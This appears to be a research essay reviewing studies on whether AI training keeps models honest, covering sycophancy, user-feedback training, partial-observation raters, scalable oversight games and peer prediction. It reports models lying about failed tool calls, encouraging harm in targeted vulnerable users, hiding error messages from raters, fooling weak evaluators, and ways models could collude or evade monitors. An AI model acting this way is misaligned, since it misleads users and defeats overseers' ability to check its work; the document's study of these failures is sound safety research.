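The rater and the user read the same kind of text, so a model's answer resembles a public message. But in ordinary preference training, what happens to the user doesn't affect the reward. The user's payoffs in the first table become zeros, the sums become 3 and −1, 1 and −2, and 3 and −1, and honesty fails in all three cases. A rater's bias can still make an answer untrustworthy when the user could have trusted it without the rater, but the user's interest in the truth no longer keeps the answer honest for either of them.

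A developer who could measure how users fared might add their payoffs to the reward, with weight h relative to the rater's. Under one-sided discipline, admitting a flaw would earn −1 + 2h, so h would have to be at least 0.5. Under subversion it would earn −2 + h, so h would have to be at least 2. Under mutual discipline, h would have to be between 0.5 and 3, because a weight above 3 would reward the model for calling sound plans flawed.

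Confessions avoid the problem in another way. They are rewarded separately from the answer, so they work like private messages, and their honesty doesn't depend on what the answer's raters like.

### Raters who reward agreement

The most studied case of a negative v₂ is sycophancy, where a model loses reward by correcting a mistaken user. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues gave the standard explanation in 2023, when they found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, even after the study controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when such a preference makes a trained model more sycophantic.

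Suppose a user is mistaken, and the starting model agrees with the user in half its answers and corrects the mistake in the other half. Corrections score 0. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers are politely supportive and score 0.41, and the rest are grovelling and score −4.6. Agreeing answers score slightly lower than corrections on average, but raters choose them in 54 per cent of comparisons between the two.

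Very light training makes agreement slightly rarer, because agreeing answers score lower on average. Stronger training favours the best-scoring answers, because it multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β). When β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 1, agreement rises from 50 to 58 per cent of answers, and when β is 0.25 it reaches 82 per cent. Grovelling disappears and polite agreement becomes more common. A developer who compared only the average scores would have expected agreement to become rarer.

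Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or an objection to a correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

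Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example with β at 1, a penalty of 0.30 would keep agreement at 50 per cent. But someone has to detect the agreement first, and they warn that a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, as Cundy and Gleave's policies did with their lie detector.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed the problem to putting too much weight on short-term preference signals.

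### Who does the rating

Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, people who rate answers to their own questions should reward sycophancy more than independent raters do. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly answers in three collections of human ratings agreed with the user. The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

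| Collection | Raters | All claims | False moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as the user | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open platform | 8.6 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | 1.5 | −2.3 |

The 23-point preference among real users fits the conjecture. But the collections also differ in their questions, their answers and the instructions to raters, so we can't tell from this comparison whether writing the question caused the difference. A cleaner test would be to have the person who wrote each question and a stranger rate the same pair of answers.

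The figures are also evidence against the idea that raters generally like flattery. Ties were the most common result in all three collections, and the preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. A reward model trained on such data could still learn to favour agreement everywhere, because that rule would predict many of the choices correctly.

### How much comes from preference training

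Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested whether preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They examined three families of small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training, and gave every copy three sycophancy tests. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The models already had at least 92 per cent of the score they would have after preference training by the end of the preceding stage, in which they learn from written examples of good answers. One of the largest rises came after preference training, when OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions increased by 11.7 points during reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which did not involve raters' taste for agreement.

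Raters may still be partly to blame. Larger commercial models that had been through preference training wrote much of the example data, so some of their raters' tastes may have reached the small models through it.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that the term sycophancy covers two behaviours with different origins. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Models that had only learned to predict text already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Those models mostly kept their answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version with further training gave up correct answers more readily after that reply.

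Suggesting a wrong answer affected the models more than expressing doubt alone. The further-trained models adopted a wrong suggestion on 12 to 52 per cent of the questions they could answer when the user made it before the question, and on 61 to 100 per cent when the user made it in reply to their answer. Preference training was again not the only cause, because the models already gave in to users after training on written examples. Preference training then reduced this tendency in one model family and increased it in another.

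Shapira and colleagues' result may help to explain the mixed effects. If a reward model scores agreement higher on some prompts and correction higher on others, training against it can increase or reduce sycophancy overall, depending on the mix of prompts and how sycophantic the language model was beforehand.

### When users do the rating

Developers could try to remove the difference between raters and users by training on users' own ratings, such as a thumbs-up. These are free and come from the people who rely on the answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with language models simulating users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the users' ratings with Kahneman–Tversky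 optimisation (KTO), which learns from ratings of single answers instead of comparisons between pairs.

In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In other settings, it learned to endorse users' political views, however extreme, and to encourage drug use, violence or theft in users who wanted approval. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds.

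Most real users would probably not reward harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-style conversations with a small group of users who rated it highly and a majority who preferred sound advice. Even when the small group was only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sound advice.

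In Farrell and Gibbons's terms, these conversations were private, so the presence of other users could not keep the model honest with vulnerable ones. Suppose 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, and harmful encouragement earns 1 more than sound advice from them and 1 less from everyone else. A model that treated all users alike would lose 0.96 per conversation on average by giving harmful encouragement. A model that can identify vulnerable users gains 0.02 on average by giving it only to them.

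The safeguards Williams and colleagues tried helped only partly. When they used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped lying about success but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice. Adding standard safety data until it made up as much as three-quarters of the total improved scores on general safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful encouragement. A model that had learned to target the 2 per cent scored no worse than the original on tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

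The experiments used simulated users, so they don't show how many real people would reward such answers. Williams and colleagues argue that a small fraction would be enough, and the result for the 2 per cent supports this as long as the model can identify those people.

Commercial models respond to information about who is asking. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 of them questions designed to tempt them into agreeing with a claim they should have challenged. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of wrong agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The profiles were synthetic and no training took place, so the study shows how sensitive finished models are to a user's identity, but not how they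 became so.

### Ratings after the outcome

The user who rates an answer also faces its consequences, but doesn't yet know them when rating it. In the booking example, the lie pleases the user at first but later leaves them stranded at the airport. Hindsight ratings, which people give after they have seen what an answer led to, would reflect what the user learned.

Suppose users rate the lie 5 at first and 1 after they miss the flight. Suppose they rate an honest admission 2 at first and 4 after they have booked elsewhere. If the later rating has weight w and the earlier one 1 − w, the lie scores 5 − 4w and the admission scores 2 + 2w. The admission scores higher only if the later rating has more than half the weight.

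Delaying the rating helps only if the harm has appeared by then. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a pleasant first experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to play down the dangers. A rating a week later would reward the same advice. Developers could avoid the wait by having another model simulate the consequences, but this corrects a false answer only if that model has the information needed to show that the answer is false.

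### AI judges as a third audience

A language model that judges answers is another audience, and its preferences may match neither the raters' nor the users', partly because of the instructions it is given. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rule for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

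They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B for 1,000 steps with GRPO, using judges that followed these rules. For each of 20 values, they trained one copy with a rule that favoured the value and another with a rule that favoured its opposite. Wrong agreement averaged 39.9 per cent in the first group and 36.9 per cent in the second, and it was higher in the first group for every value. The gap was 0.3 points after 10 steps and was still growing when training ended. But the researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to make a judge reward sycophancy, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions.

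A judge might also favour answers that resemble its own. Suppose a judge and a policy are copies of one model, whose usual answer to a question is right in state 1 and wrong in state 2. If the judge likes that answer in both states, the policy might gain 2 from the judge by giving it in state 1 and lose 2 by abandoning it in state 2. Adding a user's payoff of 1 in each state gives sums of 3 and −1, so honesty fails when the usual answer is wrong. The second view expects honest messages between parties with the same interests, but here those parties are the policy and its judge, not the policy and the user.

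Adding judges from other model families could reduce this bias. Suppose a true answer in an unfamiliar style deserves 1 point more than a false one in the policy's own style, but the related judge adds 1.5 points for the familiar style. That judge then scores the false answer half a point higher. If its scores are averaged with those of two unrelated judges, the bonus shrinks to 0.5 and the true answer scores half a point higher. This fails if all three judges learned similar preferences from similar data. To check, a developer could have each judge score true and false answers from several models and measure how many points an answer gains when it comes from the judge's own family.

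## Whether honesty survives when the model outgrows its evaluator

Combining judges from several model families can cancel out their individual preferences, but it cannot catch errors that none of them can detect. Such errors should become more common as models improve. The capability gap is the difference between what a model can do or know and what its evaluator can check. As this gap widens, the evaluator catches fewer false claims and has more trouble confirming true ones.

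### Missed lies and unconfirmed truths

Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 when the evaluator accepts its claim and 0 when the evaluator rejects it. As with confessions, honesty then earns more reward on average if the evaluator is more likely to accept a true claim than a false one.

| Evaluator | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | What earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can check most claims | 95% | 10% | Honesty |
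| Misses well-made lies | 95% | 97% | Lying |
| Rejects whatever it cannot follow | 8% | 10% | Lying |
| Somewhat worse on both counts | 60% | 40% | Honesty |

A false claim can score higher than a true one because the model can fit the false claim to what the evaluator expects, or because the true claim is difficult, as when a correct proof runs to forty pages and a wrong one takes half a page. The evaluator in the last row makes far more mistakes than the one in the first row, but honesty still gets more reward. So honesty can survive a wide gap between the model and its evaluator, as long as proving the truth stays easier than defending a lie.

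The margin has to be large if an accepted lie gets more reward than an accepted truth. In the last row, lying has the higher expected reward only if an accepted lie gets more than 1.5 times the reward of an accepted truth. The comparison must also hold for the most convincing lie the model could write, because a model can learn to evade its evaluator, as Cundy and Gleave's policies did with their detector.

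### Raters who see part of what happened

A rater who is just as clever as the model can still misjudge its work, because the rater sees less of it. When an AI agent works on a computer, most of its work happens in the background, and the rater may read only a log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) modelled this case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Their rater infers what happened from the visible evidence and scores the work accordingly, so training favours whatever looks best to the rater.

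In the paper's main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install a second program that depends on it. The driver adds 1 to the user's reward, the second program adds 10 more, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also add a command that suppresses error messages, and hiding a failure this way subtracts a further 1. A log that shows only the driver could therefore mean that the agent stopped there, or that it tried the second program, failed and hid the failure.

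Suppose the second installation succeeds half the time, and the rater thinks the two explanations of a short log are equally likely. The rater then scores a short log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5. A visible failure scores −4.

| What the agent does | True value on average | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Tries the second program and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
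| Tries the second program and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training selects the agent that hides errors, although the one that shows them serves the user better. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which occurs when a policy looks better to raters than the truly best policy and also makes them overestimate its results by more. The definition does not mention intentions, so it fits the functional sense of deception.

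Whether hiding a failure earns a higher score than showing it depends on how suspicious the rater is. If the rater thinks a short log hides a failure with probability p, the log scores 1 − 6p, which is higher than the score for a visible failure as long as p is below 5/6. Even a rater who is 80 per cent sure that the log hides a failure therefore scores it above a visible failure.

A more suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the second installation succeeds only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after installing the driver, which has a true value of 1. A rater who is 90 per cent sure that short logs hide failures scores this at −4.4. An agent that attempts the second installation anyway and shows the errors averages −2.5, in both true value and the rater's score. Training therefore reinforces the attempt, which leaves the user 3.5 worse off. Lang and colleagues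 call this overjustification: the agent does worse work to correct the rater's low opinion of it.

Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, gave a household example in the podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, hosted by Filan. A child who has to clean the house but wants to play can sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. The child can also keep carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents see it, which is overjustification. Filan compared the broom to costly signalling in economics. Emmons replied that here the agent gains from the display and the human bears the cost. In Spence's job market, workers pay for their own education.

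Lang and colleagues prove that when what happened fully determines what the rater sees, a best-looking policy that is not the best one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. How good a policy looks minus how good it is equals the rater's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The best-looking policy looks better than the truly best one but is worse, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have a larger average overestimate than the truly best policy, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

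A rater who knew exactly what the policy does and reasoned perfectly would make no such errors on average. In the first example, if the agent always tries the second program, this rater would take a short log as proof of failure. Hiding errors would then score 3, and showing them would score 3.5. The receiver in *The Algorithmic Advantage* had this kind of knowledge, but people who rate outputs do not.

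Lang and colleagues also tried building the rater's limited view into the training procedure. This produced the best policy in three of four small tests, while ordinary training never did. The procedure failed when the rater thought a short log equally likely to mean that the agent had suppressed errors or that it had not. A successful installation leaves the same log either way, so the procedure could not learn from the ratings how much the rater minded the suppression.

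### Three minutes to check a story

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of failure with human evaluators. Small models answered questions about stories averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by choosing between two answers and arguing for their choice. Other models wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

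For questions about stories, Wen and colleagues trained against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about those stories, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

| Task | Change in how often people approved | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after |
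|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues found that training barely made the models more accurate, but the trained models invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Their programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote despite being wrong. A classifier based on activations had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on these models.

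*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports problems in the code of a study that researchers often cited as evidence that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had meant to build on the study. They found that the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the story. The policy received only the opening of the story, cut to about 480 tokens. GPT-4o compared the cut and full versions and judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the cut ones lacked the information needed to answer.

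The policy was therefore unlikely to be right, and the reward model could not detect when it was. In a rerun of the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time. The model was in the position of the uninformed speaker in Hörner and Onuchic's contest, who always bluffs.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the question task with the general reward model and a newer language model that had room for the whole story. Both the policy and the reward model saw the full text, the policy reasoned before answering, and a program marked which quotations came from the story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and reward rose with it. (A training curve in the appendix shows a rise from 36 to 70 per cent.) In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed at about 50 per cent.

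Chandna and colleagues also ran the new setup with the story withheld from the reward model and truncated for the policy. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But accuracy did not fall as reward rose, whereas it had fallen in their rerun of the original code. Some of the original problem must therefore have come from the older model or from other details they changed.

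The replication covered only one of the three settings and had no human raters, so we don't know whether the repaired model would still mislead people when it was wrong. The researchers examined the programming task only briefly, and found that the training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the original study measured how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

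Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because a person with little time cannot check a long article and training software commonly cuts texts short. This seems to me a fair defence of the weak evaluator but a poor one of the weak policy, since a developer who wanted right answers would let the model read the story. The human results are still informative about the models they trained, because those models learned their arguments from a scorer that could not see the story, and the arguments then fooled people who could.

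Both versions of the question task trained the policy on approval, but only the version with too little information produced persuasion without accuracy. What the evaluator could see therefore mattered more than the use of its approval as the reward. Chandna and colleagues changed what the evaluator and the policy could see at the same time, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. A comparison by Wen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they rewarded actual correctness, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

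### Contests between unequal models

The story experiments changed what the evaluator saw but not how capable it was, whereas Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) varied capability in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Every model played both roles against many others and received an Elo rating for each role, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The researchers compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena.

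| Game | What the Houdini does | Who gains more from general capability | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers and eliminates them | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argues for an assigned answer before a judge | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a flaw in a working program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Plays an AI trying to escape a company's control | Guard | 9.4% |

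Debate comes out best, but its 51.7 per cent means almost no useful oversight, because random guessing would be right half the time. In the coding game, more capable models were better at writing a flaw that worked, but their working flaws were no more likely to escape the Guard. Greater capability can therefore help a model misbehave without making the misbehaviour harder to detect.

The estimates allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, and dividing the capability gap this way helps only if checking is already easier than evading. Suppose ratings in the game rise one point for each point of general capability, and the two roles are evenly matched at equal capability. A single check across a 400-point gap succeeds 9 per cent of the time. With two checks across 200 points, each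 succeeds 24 per cent of the time and both succeed 6 per cent of the time. If the Guard instead has a 400-point advantage at equal capability, a single check succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and both stages of a two-stage check succeed 58 per cent of the time.

Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, and none learned to do so from reward. The figures also come from lines fitted to the ratings, and those fits may not hold for other models.

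### Debates before weak judges

Debate is supposed to make checking easier. Two models argue for opposing answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's false claims, so the judge only has to follow their criticisms. Recent experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues alone.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used code and logic tasks whose answers a program could check. One model proposed an answer, and another criticised it for a weaker judge. Debate beat consultancy when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge treated the critic's points as claims to check. Debate didn't help in two pairings of models, where the critic was about as good as the judge and the judge checked far less once it had a critic to listen to. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further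 rebuttals added nothing measurable.

The weakest judges may need a less adversarial format than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two stronger models worked through their disagreement step by step until they agreed, and the judge assessed the result. This beat debate by 6.3 per cent on average with the weakest judge, but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent with two stronger judges. The paper suggests that a weak judge can verify a consensus more easily than it can settle a clever argument. But cooperation removes the rivalry that exposes lies, and a weak judge may be unable to tell a shared mistake from the truth.

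People seem to benefit from debate more reliably than AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, and more than 40 with AI judges, about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate did not help most of the AI judges the way it helped people. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79. Neither change is strong evidence. The probability of a difference that large arising by chance was 4.4 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, and about two in 40 experiments should fall below 5 per cent even if debate had no effect. Both judges also had fairly little room to improve, since they were already right 85 per cent of the time.

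Human judges can be misled by persuasion as well as by their own ignorance. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reported that AI systems persuaded people better than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. An evaluator facing such a system could accept more false claims. But persuasiveness also helps a model that is telling the truth, and comparing AI with human persuaders doesn't show whether true or false claims benefit more. An experimenter could measure this by having the same system defend true and false claims and recording how often people accept each.

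### Scoring answers against one another

Peer prediction avoids asking an evaluator whether a claim is true. Economists designed it to elicit honest reports from people when nobody knows the right answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading another's. The author of the second answer earns

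log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

where the source is the model being scored and the target is the one whose answer the expert predicts. An informative answer makes the other easier to predict, so it earns a positive score.

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, with yes and no equally likely, and each is right 80 per cent of the time, independently. If both answer honestly, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 68 per cent of the time. An expert who knows this and sees the first model's answer raises its estimate that the second model will give the same answer from 50 to 68 per cent, and lowers its estimate for the opposite answer to 32 per cent. The first model's score is the natural logarithm of the expert's new estimate for the second model's actual answer divided by the old one, which is 0.31 if the answers match and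 −0.45 if they don't.

| What the source does while the other model is honest | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reports its honest answer | 0.07 |
| Answers in a way that carries no information, and the expert knows it | 0 |
| Reports the opposite of what it believes | −0.21 |

The expert doesn't need to know the right answer, only how the models' answers tend to correlate. Qiu and colleagues show that if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. If those beliefs differ, honest reporting is still approximately an equilibrium when the pool of participants and experts is large and varied enough.

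The weak point is coordination between the models. If both models in the example always reported the opposite of what they believed, they would still agree 68 per cent of the time and score 0.07 each. If they followed a cue that the expert could not see, such as the length of the question, they would always agree and score 0.31, more than four times the honest score. Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems cover a single deceiver, not collusion. Copies of one model could cause the same problem without conspiring, because they may share the same false beliefs.

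In one training test, researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B to deceive, using 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it with DPO on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, using an expert about a sixtieth of the model's size. A 7-billion-parameter model used as an ordinary judge worked less well. But under DPO, unlike GRPO, the policy could not search for answers that exploit the score.

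Qiu and colleagues also claim that resistance to deception grows as the gap widens, where the gap is the size of the participants divided by the size of the expert. To test this, they told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive, then measured how well the scores identified the honest ones. For each group of participants, they widened the gap by using a smaller expert. Scores from smaller experts identified the honest copies better, including at gaps of more than 100 to 1. Ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing against deceivers 5 to 20 times their size.

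A smaller expert did better against the same deceivers, which isn't evidence that a fixed expert becomes harder to fool as deceivers become more capable. The theory can explain why a weak expert might be good enough, but not why it should be better than a strong one. The deceivers were also following an instruction and had not learned to beat the score. A harder test would keep the expert fixed and train increasingly capable models on its scores, with several copies learning together so that they could coordinate.

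### What a widening gap erodes

Penalties for lying weaken most when a model outgrows its evaluator. Suppose a lie gains 1 over the truth if the evaluator misses it and loses P if the evaluator catches it. If the evaluator catches a share t of lies, deterrence requires P to be greater than (1 − t)/t. P must therefore exceed 1 when the evaluator catches 50 per cent of lies, 9 when it catches 10 per cent, and 99 when it catches 1 per cent.

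The evaluator will also punish some true claims that it cannot confirm. If this happens to a share h of them, the condition becomes

(t − h)P > 1 − t

If the evaluator flags 10 per cent of lies (t) and 5 per cent of honest claims (h), the penalty P has to be above 18. If it flags both equally often, any penalty deters honesty as much as lying, so no penalty is large enough, even if the evaluator still catches some lies.

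Honesty that rests on shared interests survives better than honesty that rests on penalties, because it doesn't depend on catching lies. But a developer has to estimate how well the reward matches the receiver's needs from cases where the right answer is known, and those tend to be easier. A reward that looks aligned on those cases may favour plausible mistakes on questions that only the model can answer.

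Competition can also keep a speaker honest when the evaluator knows little. In Hörner and Onuchic's contest, the informed speaker stays honest as the judge's knowledge gets worse, although the judge chooses the bluffer more often. This protection could fail if the two speakers supported each other's claims, as two copies of one model with a shared reward might.

Software-checkable evidence remains the most reliable, because checking a proof does not require the ability to find it. A proof checker works the same way whether a student or a much more capable model wrote the proof. But when the model works on questions its users only partly understand, it is harder to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant.
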